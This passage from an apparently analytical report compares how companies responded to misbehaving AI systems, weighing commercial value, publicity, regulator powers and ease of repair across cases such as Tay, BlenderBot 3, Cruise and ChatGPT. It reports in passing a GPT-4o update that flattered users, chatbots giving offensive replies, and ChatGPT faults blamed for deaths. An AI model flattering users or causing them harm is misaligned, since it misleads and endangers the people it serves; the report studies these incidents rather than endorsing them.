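The extra press coverage of flagship models could distort the pair counts in either direction. If publicity pushes companies towards severe responses, the coverage would hide some of the leniency that these models' value brings. But reporters also write about small faults in famous products that they would ignore elsewhere. Small faults deserve mild responses, so flagship models could seem to get lenient treatment even if value had no effect.

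The GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra are the best pair of cases for separating the effect of public attention from that of commercial value. Both were new versions of OpenAI's flagship, and in both cases the harm was mostly potential. Screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery had spread widely before OpenAI acted, whereas newspapers seem to have reported GPT-6.1's problem only after OpenAI had decided not to release it. Both times, customers ended up with an earlier model. OpenAI therefore didn't need publicity to respond this severely, at least when it had another model to offer. Publicity may still have made it act faster on GPT-4o.

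### Regulators and ease of repair

Regulators, courts or prosecutors were involved before the most severe step in six of the 21 cases. The median severity in those six is 4, compared with 5 in the other 15. Regulators probably step in where companies have the most to lose from acting on their own, since all six cases concern medium- or high-value systems and three involve actual or alleged deaths or serious injuries. The lower median doesn't mean that regulators make companies more lenient.

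A regulator's powers seem to matter more than whether one is involved. Cruise and ChatGPT are the best pair for separating the effect of those powers from that of commercial value, because both were high-value systems on which their developers depended, and both cases have the highest harm grade. California had the power to suspend Cruise's permits and used it, whereas the families and states that sued OpenAI had to ask a court for damages or changes. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, while OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because nobody disputes that the Cruise taxi injured a pedestrian, but OpenAI denies responsibility for the deaths in the ChatGPT case.

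It also matters who took each action. Popchanovska and colleagues label a regulator's action separately from the change it forces a company to make. Under this approach, the loss of Cruise's California permits was the state's decision, and only the national halt two days later was Cruise's.

Ease of repair is harder to separate from value. The best test compares the GPT-4o update with the ChatGPT lawsuits, which involve the same company, product and year. OpenAI rolled back the flattering update but only patched the faults that families blamed for deaths. The product was equally valuable both times, so value can't explain the difference, but ease of repair can, because OpenAI had a fallback only for the update.

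The eight high-value systems, including these two cases, show a similar pattern. The three with a clear fallback have severity grades of 4, 5 and 5. The five without one have grades of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6, and the 6 is for Cruise, which had already lost its California permits. The cost model predicts this pattern, but eight cases are too few to prove anything.

### Changing norms and missing incidents

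Companies may have become more tolerant of misbehaving chatbots between 2016 and 2026, as the public got used to them and competition increased. If so, comparing Tay with any later flagship product would exaggerate the effect of commercial value. Tay and BlenderBot 3 are the best pair for testing whether tolerance grew, since both earned little or nothing and both produced offensive replies. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016, but Meta left BlenderBot 3 running in 2022.

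That could reflect growing tolerance, but it could equally reflect differences between the companies or the systems, since Meta withdrew Galactica only three months later. Tay is also the only case in the table from before 2022. The table therefore provides almost no evidence of how norms changed in the first six years of the period, and little for the rest.

The largest gap is incidents that nobody reported. Richards and colleagues note that the press favours surprising or controversial incidents, and that the reports in the AI Incident Database are almost all in English. Allmendinger and colleagues add that incident databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. They found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company that files with the US financial regulator, except Google's parent, Alphabet. The 21 cases have the same slant. None involves a major Chinese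 model, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

No comparison can reveal what is missing from the table, but comparing the prototype with GPT-5.6 Sol is less affected by this problem. Both became known through the Hugging Face break-in, so neither is in the table because of how OpenAI treated it. Their severity grades, 6 for the prototype and 3 for Sol, fit the value explanation. But the prototype did most of the damage, so we can't separate the effect of value from that of harm even with this pair.
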